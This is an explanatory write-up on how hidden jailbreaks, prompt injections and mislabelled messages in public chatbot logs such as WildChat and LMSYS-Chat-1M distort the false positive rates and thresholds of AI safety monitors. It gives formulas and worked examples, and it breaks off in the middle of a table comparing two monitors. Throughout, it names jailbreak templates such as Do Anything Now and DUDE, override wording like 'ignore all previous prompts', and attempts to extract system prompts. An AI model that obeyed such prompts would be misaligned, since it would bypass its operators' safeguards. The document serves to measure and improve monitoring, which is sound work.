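# Hidden attacks and wrong labels in chat logs used as benign traffic

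## Background: how a monitor's false positive rate is measured

A safety monitor reads the messages between people and a language model and flags those that appear harmful. Companies run monitors because safety training alone does not reliably stop a model from helping with harmful tasks such as cyberattacks. A monitor can miss a harmful message or flag a harmless one, which is called a false positive. To measure the false positive rate, researchers run the monitor on a large set of messages they take to be harmless, called the benign reference, and count the flags. They often draw this set from public logs of chatbot conversations, such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Those logs also contain attacks, and when the monitor correctly flags one, the evaluator counts it as a false positive.

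### From score to flag

Some monitors are ordinary text classifiers. Others are guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to label messages as safe or unsafe, or general-purpose models that receive a written policy along with the message. A probe is a much smaller model that reads activations, the internal numbers a language model computes as it processes text. Probes need little extra compute, since the language model computes its activations anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026).

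Most of these designs produce a score. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, used the probability that a guard model assigns to the word "unsafe". The operator picks a threshold, and the monitor flags every message that scores above it. Systems differ in what they do with flagged messages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A probe reads every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then refuses 0.05% of queries, based on the combined score of the probe and the classifier.

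A published false positive rate depends on which events its authors counted as flags. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own filter, which can allow a request, refer it to a person or deny it. Its false positive rate was 11.70% if referrals and denials both count as flags, and 1.51% if only denials do.

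Recall is the share of attacks that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Operators usually start by choosing a false positive budget, the highest rate they will accept, and derive the threshold from it. They score every message in the benign reference, sort the scores, and place the threshold so that only the budgeted share lies above it. Karne did this with 10,000 WildChat prompts and a budget of 1%, which allows 100 flagged prompts. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated to 0.1% of WildChat in their development tests. Researchers then measure recall on a separate set of attacks at the same threshold, so a fault in the benign reference also affects the recall figure.

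### Why budgets are as low as 1% or 0.1%

Nearly all traffic to a chatbot is harmless, so even a small false positive rate produces many false alarms. For example, a service might receive a million messages a day, 1,000 of them attacks, and its monitor might catch 900 of those.

| False positive rate | Harmless messages flagged | Attacks flagged | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
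| 10% | 99,900 | 900 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 900 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 900 | 47% |

The table holds recall fixed to isolate the effect of the false positive rate, but a real monitor would catch fewer attacks at lower false positive rates. At a 1% rate, reviewers would still read eleven false alarms for every attack, and if the service refused every flagged message, it would turn away almost 10,000 ordinary messages a day.

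*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern in tests of detectors for AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a randomly chosen attack outscored a randomly chosen non-attack 88% of the time. When 2% of cases were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its false positive rate also depended on which harmless cases were used. At the same threshold, it flagged 11.8% of benign runs and 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harder to tell from attacks.

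Kramár and colleagues account for this concern when they choose a threshold. They minimise an error score that weights the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate.

### Jailbreaks, injections and borderline requests

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give help that it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. Many jailbreaks ask the model to play a role. In one example from *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a user tells a chatbot to become another AI called DUDE, which can do anything.

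Prompt injection is text meant to replace the instructions a model received from its operator or user. For example, someone asks an assistant to summarise an email, and the email contains a line telling the assistant to drop the summary and write a poem. Both that line and the DUDE prompt can be written without offensive words, which matters for the filters described below.

A borderline request is one that careful readers would label differently, or that some reasonable policies allow and others forbid. Many are about computer security. For example, the benign data of Kramár and colleagues, which security experts labelled, includes a request to explain how the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax exploited a flaw in Apache Struts, a piece of web software. A student or a journalist might well ask this, but an operator whose policy forbids any account of how an exploit works could still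 want the monitor to flag it.

### Where the chat logs come from

Large chatbot companies hold vast numbers of real conversations but seldom release them (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023, *LMSYS-Chat-1M*). So researchers outside those companies offered the public a free chatbot and published what people typed.

Zheng and colleagues gathered a million conversations between April and August 2023 on a website where they hosted 25 models. Visitors could chat with one model or compare two side by side without paying or registering, and they consented by accepting the terms of use. The team counted 210,479 users by IP address. The conversations were in 154 languages, and nearly half were with one open model, Vicuna-13B. The team tried to remove personal information but kept unsafe conversations so that others could study them. They also attached the output of OpenAI's moderation filter to every message.

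ToxicChat comes from the same source and is far smaller. Lin and colleagues sampled April 2023 traffic from the Vicuna demonstration site, kept only English opening messages, and released 10,166 of them with labels for toxicity and jailbreaking.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, created WildChat by offering free access to ChatGPT through a public web application to people who agreed to the anonymous collection of their transcripts. The first large version, WildChat-1M, contains a million conversations with more than 2.5 million turns. The project page lists the collection dates as 9 April 2023 to 30 April 2024. The institute warns that WildChat's users leaned towards developers and other IT people, and that anonymity may have encouraged conversations that people would avoid on a site requiring registration.

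A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to 1 August 2025. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) reports that its models range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1-mini and o1, and *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) reports 1.8 million users. Despite its name, the public version contains only 3.2 million conversations. The publishers removed another 1.54 million as toxic, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026).

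The same paper's counts show about 330,000 duplicate entries in the public version and about 759,000 further conversations that also appear in WildChat-1M. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) estimates that more than 200,000 transcripts probably came from one person running an automated agent. Repetition on this scale directly affects a false positive rate, because a monitor that flags one template will flag every copy of it, and the evaluator will count each copy as a separate mistake.

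### Why evaluators prefer logs to written instructions

An alternative to chat logs is a set of prompts that people wrote for the purpose. Dolly, for example, consists of about 15,000 instructions and answers that Databricks employees wrote in 2023. Such sets contain few attacks, because the writers had no reason to produce any. They also contain little of what real users send, such as pasted error logs, half-finished sentences, switches of language in mid-conversation and long role-play. A monitor can therefore have a low false positive rate on these prompts but a much higher one on real traffic.

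*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) reports tests of a jailbreak detector on synthetic benign conversations and on real ones from WildChat. A threshold that flagged 8.74% of the synthetic conversations flagged 90.85% of the real ones. Hidden attacks cannot plausibly account for a gap of that size. The detector had never been exposed to ordinary traffic, and an operator who trusted the synthetic figure would have blocked about nine in ten real conversations.

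Real logs only approximate the traffic a particular monitor will face, and they differ from one another. Karne built a second pool from LMSYS-Chat-1M with the same filters and found that thresholds set to flag 1% of WildChat flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of the LMSYS pool. Cunningham and colleagues found lower rates on Anthropic's production traffic, where two systems they had calibrated to refuse 0.1% of WildChat refused 0.073% and 0.038% of queries. Attacks in the logs could explain part of these differences, but so could the mix of languages and topics, and the rates alone do not separate the two.

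### Unflagged messages counted as benign

Nobody has read and labeled a million conversations, so evaluators assume a message is benign if no filter flagged it. Karne's pool, for example, consists of opening messages from WildChat-1M, minus duplicates, very long messages, conversations flagged as toxic and anything that overlapped with training data. None of these steps involves a person checking whether a message is an attack.

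Using chat logs as benign traffic is common today. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) used 400 WildChat-4.8M conversations as benign sessions and set thresholds on half of them. Its strictest false positive limit, 2%, allows four flags among those 200 sessions, so two hidden attacks could account for half of the allowed flags. Companies with their own data make a similar assumption. Kramár and colleagues include random samples of user traffic among the prompts on which their probes should stay below the threshold.

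Even ToxicChat, which people labelled, relies partly on this assumption. Human annotators read 5,634 of its 10,166 messages. The rest count as non-toxic because Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer, gave them very low scores. Lin and colleagues tested this shortcut on 720 messages they had labelled by hand, and it missed one of the 48 toxic ones. That is somewhat reassuring, but 48 cases are few, and the shortcut used a far more cautious cut-off than moderation filters normally do.

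At their usual settings, the filters perform much worse. On ToxicChat, OpenAI's moderation filter caught 11.7% of the toxic messages and 10.5% of the jailbreaks. The filter flagged about 5% of conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, but Zheng and colleagues read samples and found many potentially harmful conversations that it had missed. They warned that its recall may be low.

The filter's purpose is part of the explanation. Zheng and colleagues report that its categories are sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm. Neither an injected instruction to ignore the operator nor a polite request for working malware fits any of these. A message can pass the filter because it is harmless, because the filter made a mistake, or because the filter had no category for that kind of harm, and it gets the same label in each case.

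A hidden attack is a jailbreak, injection or plainly harmful request that ends up in the benign reference under a benign label. Every large dataset has label errors, but this kind does much more damage than random ones. Suppose 10,000 messages include 50 attacks, and annotators mislabel 1% of the messages at random. About 100 harmless messages drop out of the benign reference, which leaves the false positive rate roughly unchanged, and on average only 0.5 attacks are added to the reference.

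Now suppose that a filter does the labelling and misses 40 of the 50 attacks, which then enter the benign reference. A monitor with 90% recall on those 40 flags 36 of them, and if it also flags 0.1% of the harmless messages, that adds about ten more. The evaluator counts 46 false alarms and reports a false positive rate of 0.46%, when the true rate is 0.1%. A weaker monitor that misses the same kinds of attacks as the filter would flag fewer of the 40 and so appear more accurate on harmless traffic. The size of the error depends on the monitor's recall on these particular attacks, which may well be lower than its recall on a standard benchmark because the filter missed all of them.

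## Find out what the public chat logs contain

The teams that published these logs counted toxic messages, and much later research relies on their counts. Far fewer people have counted attacks. The toxicity counts still matter because evaluators use the same flags to remove conversations before treating the rest as benign.

### Toxic messages in WildChat

In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran OpenAI's moderation filter and Detoxify over WildChat-1M. Detoxify is an open-source classifier that scores text for insults, threats, obscenity and similar qualities. The team counted a message as toxic if Detoxify scored it above 0.1, a low cut-off.

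| Share flagged | Detoxify | OpenAI Moderation | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User messages | 8.12% | 6.05% | 10.46% | 3.73% |
| Chatbot replies | 3.91% | 5.18% | 6.58% | 2.50% |

The release contains 2,639,415 turns, each consisting of a user message and the reply, so 10.46% comes to about 276,000 user messages.

The detectors often disagreed. Both flagged only about a third of the user messages that at least one of them flagged. The team read some of the messages that only one detector had flagged and judged most of them toxic, so each detector misses many toxic messages that the other catches.

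The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many toxic messages both detectors miss. Moderation flagged 46% of the messages that Detoxify flagged. If it also catches 46% of all toxic messages, then about 13.2% of user messages are toxic, and 2.7% are toxic but not flagged by either detector. This assumes that the detectors err independently and every flag is correct. Detectors that react to similar words probably miss the same messages, which would make the true figure higher than the estimate, while false flags would make it lower.

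Sexual content accounts for 88.51% of the WildChat user messages that Moderation flagged. The dataset's toxicity rate therefore mostly measures how often people asked for sexual material, and we can learn little from it about requests for malware or weapons.

WildChat has more of this material than other collections. Zhao and colleagues found that Moderation flagged 0.00% of user messages in Dolly, 0.53% in the crowdsourced Open Assistant set, and 3.08% in a sample of 1,000 examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M. *ShareChat* (2025) reports 2.9% for conversations from five chatbot platforms. *sharetrawl* has since extended that collection to 244,484 publicly shared conversations. Links to the WildChat service circulated on Reddit, and Zhao and colleagues warn that users from Reddit communities may be overrepresented.

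### Seven copied jailbreaks

Zhao and colleagues also looked for jailbreaks directly. Many of those they found were exact copies of prompts circulating online, and they counted the seven most prominent. They called an attempt successful if either detector flagged the chatbot's reply.

| Jailbreak prompt | Users | Success rate | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Anything Now | 531 | 15.83% | 2,337 |
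| NsfwGPT | 294 | 68.34% | 1,684 |
| Narotica | 211 | 61.82% | 3,903 |
| EroticaChan | 88 | 65.91% | 883 |
| Alphabreak | 72 | 38.42% | 356 |
| 4chan user | 56 | 60.78% | 408 |
| JailMommy | 45 | 71.16% | 274 |

The counts add up to 9,845, but the paper does not define an occurrence. If it means a turn, these prompts appear in 0.37% of turns. If it means a conversation, they appear in 0.95% of the release's 1,039,785 conversations. The count leaves out less popular jailbreaks and ones that people wrote themselves, so the share of jailbreaks in the full log must be higher.

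A toxicity filter would keep some of the 9,845 jailbreak attempts out of a benign reference. Going by the success rates, neither detector flagged the reply in about 4,750 cases, of which about 1,970 used the Do Anything Now prompt. It is not reported whether the detectors flagged the user's messages in these cases. Where they did not, the jailbreak stays in the log as an apparently harmless conversation. Failed jailbreaks are especially likely to become hidden attacks, because a refusal contains nothing toxic for a filter to find.

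Models also became harder to jailbreak during the collection period. In April and May 2023, the share of toxic replies was higher than the share of toxic user messages. The share of toxic replies fell sharply after OpenAI updated its models at the end of June. The same prompt could therefore have produced a flagged conversation in May and an unflagged one in July.

Because many prompts are copies, any percentage depends on how an evaluator handles duplicates. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that a single prompt template appears in 81,196 WildChat conversations, and that only 384,336 conversations remained after near-duplicates were removed. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) describes a similar clean-up of LMSYS-Chat-1M, which removed prompts probably sent by scripts and cut the English conversations from 777,000 to 295,000. Such a clean-up would also remove most copies of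 Narotica or Do Anything Now, but it would leave a jailbreak written for a single use. An evaluator therefore needs a contamination rate for the exact version of the data they use, after deduplication.

### Flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M

Zheng and colleagues used only OpenAI's filter, which flagged 54,427 of their million conversations. It flagged 33,968 for sexual content, 21,167 for harassment, 9,499 for violence, 3,591 for hate and 863 for self-harm. A conversation can fall into several categories.

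This 5.4% is not comparable with the 6.05% for WildChat. Zheng and colleagues counted a conversation as flagged if the filter flagged any message in it, from the user or the model, which gave longer conversations more chances to be flagged. The WildChat team's small sample suggests that the filter flags individual messages from LMSYS users about half as often as those from WildChat users.

Zheng and colleagues doubted the filter's recall, so they expected the log to hold more harmful content than this count suggests. To test moderation models on hard cases, they collected 110 toxic messages that one version of the filter had failed to flag. The next version scored 0.36 on the resulting test, where 1 is perfect, and GPT-4 scored 0.71. These scores don't measure the share of all toxic messages that the filter misses, because the test was deliberately built from messages it had missed. They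 do suggest that a newer version of the same filter would still have missed many of the toxic messages in the log that the earlier version missed.

The flag rate also varies widely between models in the same log. The filter flagged at least one user message in 3.2% of conversations with Vicuna-13B, 2.8% with Llama-2-13B-chat and 22.8% with Vicuna-33B. Perhaps users who wanted sexual role-play favored a model that would provide it. A sample of conversations with only one or two models could contain a much higher or lower share of flagged conversations than the whole log.

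### How WildTeaming mined both logs for jailbreaks

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) collected jailbreaks from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M to attack and train models. It started with single-turn conversations in which OpenAI's filter had flagged the prompt or the reply. It included flagged replies because the filter sometimes misses a subtle harmful prompt.

They then sent each prompt to Tulu2-7B, a model with light safety training, and used the guard model Llama Guard to judge the answers. They kept the prompts that drew a harmful answer, 7,873 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 8,981 from WildChat. After reading about 200 of these, they defined 35 jailbreak tactics. They then used GPT-4 to find uses of a tactic across the whole collection, and grouped the 105,438 results into 5,688 clusters.

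All 16,854 prompts come from flagged conversations, so an evaluator who drops flagged conversations has already removed them. The project did not search the unflagged conversations, where hidden attacks would be, so dividing 16,854 by the size of the two logs would not give a contamination rate. The results are still useful for deciding how to search for hidden attacks. Because the flagged conversations alone contain thousands of tactic clusters, a search for a few famous templates is unlikely to find most of the jailbreaks in the unflagged ones.

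### Why a toxicity flag is a poor stand-in for an attack

A jailbreak such as the DUDE prompt can work without offensive words, and the harmful request may not come until the next message. If the benign reference contains only opening messages, as Karne's does, the evaluator never sees that request.

Lin and colleagues labelled toxicity and jailbreaking separately in ToxicChat, so the dataset can show how many jailbreaks a filter misses. They found that 7.10% of messages were toxic and 1.75%, or about 178, were jailbreaks. OpenAI's filter caught only about one in ten of the jailbreaks, so deleting every message it flagged would still leave jailbreaks as about 1.6% of the remaining messages.

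That is more than the 1% of messages that many evaluators allow a monitor to flag. The estimate comes from two weeks of traffic to one demonstration site in spring 2023, so other logs could differ a lot. It may be too low even for that site, because nobody read the messages that Perspective gave very low toxicity scores.

Lin and colleagues also trained the same small classifier on different data. After training on a combination of six older toxicity datasets, it caught 37.2% of the toxic messages in ToxicChat but only 5.1% of the jailbreaks. After training on ToxicChat itself, it caught 68.7% of the toxic messages and 83.5% of the jailbreaks. So a small classifier can learn to recognise most jailbreaks, but it learns little about them from examples of abusive language.

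Some flagged messages are not attacks. A request for an explicit story may break a chatbot's rules on sexual content, but a monitor for cyberattacks or biological weapons should not flag it. An evaluator who removes all flagged conversations before testing such a monitor discards harmless messages that the monitor would receive in use. Some of those messages, such as long role-play scenarios, may be the most likely to cause false alarms.

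Zheng and colleagues used toxicity flags to count jailbreaks, labelling any conversation with a flagged user message a jailbreak "attempt". Of the 7,083 attempts they list for Vicuna-33B, 6,721 succeeded, and most involved sexual content. They describe Vicuna as having no safety-related training. If a model was never trained to refuse a request, the user has no safeguard to get around, so the request is not a jailbreak in the usual sense.

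Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, applied a similar rule to 2,224,629 conversations from six sources, including both logs. They defined a jailbreak as any conversation that produces harmful or inappropriate content, whatever the user intended, because intent is hard to measure in real data. In practice, they counted a jailbreak as successful if both the user and the model scored above 0.5 for toxicity, and as unsuccessful if only the user did. They found 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures, together 5.0% of all conversations.

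The paper's main finding was that jailbreaks are hardly more complex than ordinary conversations. Nearly all the differences between the groups, on measures such as length, vocabulary and predictability, were negligible. The definition of a jailbreak could explain this, because it includes a one-line request for an obscene story, if the user gets the story, but excludes an elaborate, clean-worded prompt that produces working malware. The finding may well be true of toxic conversations, but it is weak evidence about jailbreaks, and the 5.0% should not be used as an estimate of contamination.

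A conversation's source is also not enough to tell whether it is an attack. Three of the six sources came from communities where people might be expected to attack models, and two of those sources were linked to the hacker convention DEF CON. Creo and colleagues read samples from these three and found that most conversations were not jailbreak attempts. Many users were asking general knowledge questions or testing what the system could do.

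### Prompt injections in the logs

There appears to be no published figure for how common prompt injections are in WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M. They are hard to count partly because an injection is usually defined by whose instructions the text tries to replace. In a plain chat, the only earlier instructions may be the user's own, so a user who tells the chatbot to ignore everything so far may just have changed their mind.

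*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) includes several such messages among its examples of benign prompts. In one, the user tells the assistant to ignore all previous prompts except the first, then asks whether a taxi fare to work can be claimed as an expense. Another opens with the Do Anything Now text, then asks for help adding up some figures. A monitor that looks for typical attack wording would probably flag both. Those flags would be false positives if the policy forbids only harmful purposes and not the wording itself.

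Some users went further and put an invented or copied chat history into their first message to get around the service's restrictions. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports many such cases in the non-toxic part of WildChat-4.8M. The authors removed them by searching for labels such as "System:" and "Assistant:", but give no count. A count based on those labels would be too high, because it would include people who pasted a transcript to get a summary.

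Users can also paste documents that contain injections they don't know about. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) documents 15,300 injection strings on public web pages, most of them variations on a few templates. A user who copies such a page into a chatbot sends an honest request together with hostile text, and a toxicity filter is unlikely to flag either.

A related attack tries to extract information that the operator keeps private, such as the system prompt, the instructions an operator gives a model before the user's first message. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) found such attempts in WildChat even after excluding all conversations flagged as toxic. They identified 14,727 prompts about security and privacy and read 450 of them closely. In 27 of the 450, users were trying to learn about the system itself, for example by asking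 for its API key, the secret code that gives a program access to the model. Some of the 27 were harmless questions, such as whether the chatbot learns from its conversations.

Similarly, ToxicChat labels a message that asks to see other users' prompts as non-harmful. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) lists it among the messages with that label that the authors' probes flagged. The evaluation counted the flag as an error, although the authors considered it reasonable.

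### What the "non-toxic" subsets leave in

The publishers of WildChat offer versions with toxic conversations removed, and many evaluators start from these. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes a subset of 529,428 conversations that had passed OpenAI's filter. The public version of WildChat-4.8M is much larger and, according to *Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), leaves out conversations flagged as toxic and those identified as coming from minors.

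The toxicity filter removed 1.54 million conversations from WildChat-4.8M, almost a third of the total. Yet *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), which annotated story requests in the latest version, reports that erotic, explicit and toxic content is still prevalent. Many of the requests are openly explicit, and others were hard to label because they fall between body humour and eroticism.

Jailbreaks also remain. After dropping the flagged conversations, Kim and colleagues inspected the 200 longest prompts and 500 random ones. The long prompts were mostly jailbreak attempts, coding requests or writing tasks with large blocks of pasted text. The team then discarded every prompt over 7,000 characters and shorter prompts that began with known jailbreak phrases, which reduced the set from 2.3 million prompts to 1.7 million. They do not report how many of the discarded prompts were jailbreaks.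 A length limit also removes harmless code and documents, but it may catch some jailbreaks that a toxicity filter misses.

Even after this cleaning, 31 of the 450 prompts that the team read closely asked for help with an attack or exploit. One person wanted to build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, "for educational purposes". Another posed as a security consultant and asked for a list of 100 browser exploits. These prompts show that plainly worded harmful requests survive the toxicity filter, but they can't be used to estimate a rate for WildChat because the team drew equal numbers of prompts from nine security topics.

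*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) gives the clearest estimate of how much harmful content remains after flagged messages are removed. To collect benign traffic, the paper pooled 803,108 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildChat-1M and three smaller sets. Removing everything flagged in the source datasets left about 787,000 messages. Some were still harmful, so two language models labelled every message as safe or unsafe, and a third settled the 18,412 disagreements. This left 754,707 messages labelled safe.

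The original flags removed about 16,000 messages, and the panel rejected another 32,000, or 4.1% of the supposedly clean pool. That 4.1% includes offensive material as well as attacks, because "unsafe" covers both, and the models will have made some mistakes, so it isn't a contamination rate. But if only a quarter of the rejected messages were attacks, they would still make up about 1% of the pool.

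The authors also tried a stricter filter, a single model told to accept only clearly benign requests, which kept just 560,144 messages. It rejected jailbreak and role-play templates, but also messages with nothing worse than mild profanity. Real users send such borderline messages, so the authors describe their measured false positive rates as a lower bound on the rates in a deployed system.

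## Work out how hidden attacks distort the measured rate

Suppose that a share p of the benign reference consists of hidden attacks. The monitor flags a share f of the truly benign messages, which is its true false positive rate, and a share t of the hidden attacks, which is its recall on them. Because the evaluator counts every flag as a false alarm, the apparent false positive rate a is a weighted average of f and t:

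a = (1 − p)f + p·t

Subtracting f from both sides gives the error:

a − f = p(t − f)

The error grows with the contamination rate and with the monitor's ability to tell attacks from ordinary messages.

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) found hidden jailbreaks in 0.274% of a set of WildChat prompts. Most of the worked examples below use that contamination rate, and their other numbers are illustrative. Suppose a monitor has an actual false positive rate of 0.1% and flags 90% of hidden attacks. A reference set of 100,000 messages then contains 274 attacks, and the monitor flags about 247 of them along with about 100 benign messages. The evaluator counts all of these flags as false positives, though about 70% are correct detections, and so reports a false positive rate of 0.35%, about 3.5 times the actual rate.

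The measured rate can also be too low, if the monitor flags hidden attacks less often than ordinary messages, but the error is then small. A monitor that misses every hidden attack has a measured rate of (1 − p)f, which is 0.0997% in this example instead of 0.1%. In practice, hidden attacks either raise the measured rate or leave it almost unchanged.

### The same formula in older work

*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) derives the formula above for any classifier. The work was motivated by a problem in nuclear safeguards, where a detector has to tell neutrons from gamma rays. No laboratory can collect a pure sample of either, because fission emits both and background radiation adds more. The paper therefore treats each sample as a mixture, with some share coming from the other class. Later papers call such samples mutually contaminated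 distributions.

A benign reference with hidden attacks is one such sample. The attack set is another if some of its messages are harmless, which lowers the measured recall. If 5% of an attack set is harmless, a monitor that catches 95% of real attacks will appear to catch only about 90%.

Positive-unlabelled learning covers the case where only the negatives are contaminated. The researcher has reliable examples of one class and a large pool of unlabelled examples. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, give an example from molecular biology. An experiment can show that a protein has a certain activity, but a failed experiment doesn't show that the protein lacks it. Biologists who count the remaining proteins as negatives make the same assumption as an evaluator who counts unflagged chat messages as benign. Jain and colleagues'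 proof contains the same formula for the apparent false positive rate.

Much of this theory assumes that label errors occur at random within each class, but in a filtered chat log they do not. The formula for a still holds as long as t is the monitor's recall on the attacks that the filter missed. Solving the formula for f using recall from a standard benchmark may subtract too much.

### Why small budgets suffer most

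The error p(t − f) hardly changes as the true false positive rate falls, so it makes up a larger share of the measured rate. The table keeps the contamination rate at 0.274% and recall on the hidden attacks at 90%.

| True false positive rate | Apparent rate | Apparent ÷ true |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.2% | 1.02 |
| 1% | 1.24% | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.35% | 3.5 |
| 0.01% | 0.26% | 26 |

The measured rate cannot fall below p·t, here about 0.25%, however good the monitor becomes. If a developer cut the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic from 0.1% to 0.01%, the measured rate would drop by only a quarter.

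Medical researchers have studied the same error at a scale where it has little effect. In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations on Evaluation*, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated testing a diagnostic model against labels that a language model had extracted from radiology reports. They generated 10,000 cases and let the labeller make errors in up to 10% of the diseased and the healthy cases. When 10% of the cases had the disease, a perfect diagnostic model still appeared to have a specificity (one minus the false positive rate) above 98%, which the team reasonably described as stable.

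If a labeller misses 10% of the diseased cases but gets every healthy case right, 100 of the 1,000 diseased cases join the 9,000 healthy ones under a healthy label. The perfect model detects all 100, and the evaluator counts them as false positives among 9,100 cases, so the apparent false positive rate is 1.1% although the true rate is zero. A hospital would probably not care whether specificity was 98.9% or 100%, but an operator with a 0.1% limit on false positives would conclude that the monitor's rate was 11 times the limit.

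Chavoshi and colleagues advise people who label rare conditions to put specificity first. When disease is rare, a labeller that wrongly marks a small share of healthy people as diseased can add almost as many false cases as there are real ones, which ruins the estimate of the model's sensitivity. Someone measuring a monitor's false positive rate instead needs, above all, a labeller that misses very few attacks. If 1% of a raw log consists of attacks, the labeller must find about 99% of them to bring contamination down to 0.01%, a tenth of an allowed false positive rate of 0.1%.

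### When the reference also sets the threshold

In the examples so far, the monitor's threshold is fixed and only the reported rate is wrong. If the evaluator uses the same reference to set the threshold, the apparent rate equals the budget by construction, and the hidden attacks distort the monitor's behavior instead.

With a budget of 1%, the monitor may flag 1,000 of 100,000 messages. If it still catches 90% of the 274 hidden attacks at that threshold, 247 of the flagged messages are attacks and 753 are benign. The true false positive rate is therefore about 0.76%. The operator was willing to accept 1%, so the threshold is higher than necessary, and the monitor misses attacks that a correctly set threshold would catch.

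With a budget of 0.1%, the monitor may flag only 100 messages, fewer than the number of hidden attacks, so it can catch at most 36% of them. This limit applies even to a perfect monitor, one that scores every attack above every benign message. Some threshold would let that monitor catch every attack without false alarms, but calibration on this reference puts the threshold in the middle of the attacks' scores.

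The recall the monitor loses on a separate attack set depends on how those attacks score. If they resemble the hidden ones, about two thirds of them will also fall below the threshold. If they are cruder and score higher, the monitor may lose little recall on that set but still lose a lot on the subtler attacks that real users send.

Piet and colleagues report that their best detector reached 99.7% recall at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They had found and relabelled 54 jailbreaks among 19,704 prompts. Had they left those jailbreaks in the benign set, a 0.1% false positive rate would have allowed only 19 flags across the whole set, so the detector could have caught at most about a third of the 54. Recall on any attacks that scored like them could not have come near 99.7%.

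When the reference is small, the outcome depends partly on luck. A random sample of 1,000 messages at this contamination rate has a 94% chance of including at least one hidden attack, and a 0.1% budget allows one flag. In most such samples, a good monitor's threshold would depend on an attack's score.

### Evidence from other kinds of detector

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, analysed this kind of threshold setting for outlier detectors, which flag anything that differs from a reference set. Conformal methods set the threshold from the reference scores and guarantee the false positive rate, provided the reference is clean. For a contaminated reference, the team proved an upper limit on the true rate. In the notation used here, with a budget α, n₀ benign messages and n₁ hidden attacks, it is:

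f ≤ α − n₁(t − α)/(n₀ + 1)

The true rate stays below the budget if the detector flags more than the budgeted share of the hidden outliers. If it flags less than that share, for instance because the outliers were designed to score low, the guarantee can fail. Bashari and colleagues consider this uncommon in practice, but attackers do design jailbreaks to escape detection, so the exception deserves more attention in chat logs than in most of the team's datasets. Even so, the excess would be small at low contamination. With p = 0.274% and a 1% budget, missing every hidden attack would raise the true rate only to about 1.003%.

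The team also tested six sets of images with a target rate of 1%. When outliers made up 1%, 3% and 5% of the reference, the true false positive rate averaged 0.8%, 0.5% and 0.4%. Detectors with a clean reference would have caught 17%, 55% and 96% more outliers. The formula for a implies that the detector caught only about a fifth of the hidden outliers at 1% contamination. With a more accurate detector, hidden outliers would have made up more of the 1% of the reference that it flagged.

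A second line of research, Neyman-Pearson classification, holds one error rate below a limit and minimises the other, which is what an operator with a false positive budget wants. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when some of the labels are wrong. In one example, the scores of the two classes follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and 15% of the apparent negatives are really positives. A threshold of 2.52 flags 5% of the apparent negatives but only 0.6% of the true negatives, and it catches 30% of the positives. A threshold that flagged 5% of the true negatives would catch 64% of the positives.

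Yao and colleagues repeated the comparison on 4,601 emails. They switched some of the training labels so that 5% of the mail labeled legitimate was spam and 5% of the mail labeled spam was legitimate. They wanted at most a 10% chance that a classifier would flag more than 10% of legitimate mail. When they ignored the label errors, a logistic regression classifier never flagged more than 10% of legitimate mail in 1,000 runs, but it missed 27% of the spam. After a correction that used the true error levels, it missed 21% of the spam and exceeded the 10% limit in 8% of runs. The other three classifiers they tried also caught more spam after the correction.

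These contamination rates are far higher than the 0.274% in WildChat, but the budgets are also far higher than 0.1%. Bashari and colleagues found that outliers mainly distort the upper tail of the scores, so they matter less as the target rate rises. A small contamination rate can therefore do as much harm at a 0.1% budget as a large one does at 5% or 10%.

### How the worse monitor can appear better

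The error depends on t, so it differs between two monitors tested on the same reference. Suppose 0.5% of the reference consists of hidden attacks, and we compare two imaginary monitors at fixed thresholds.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| True false positive rate | 0.1% | 0.2% |
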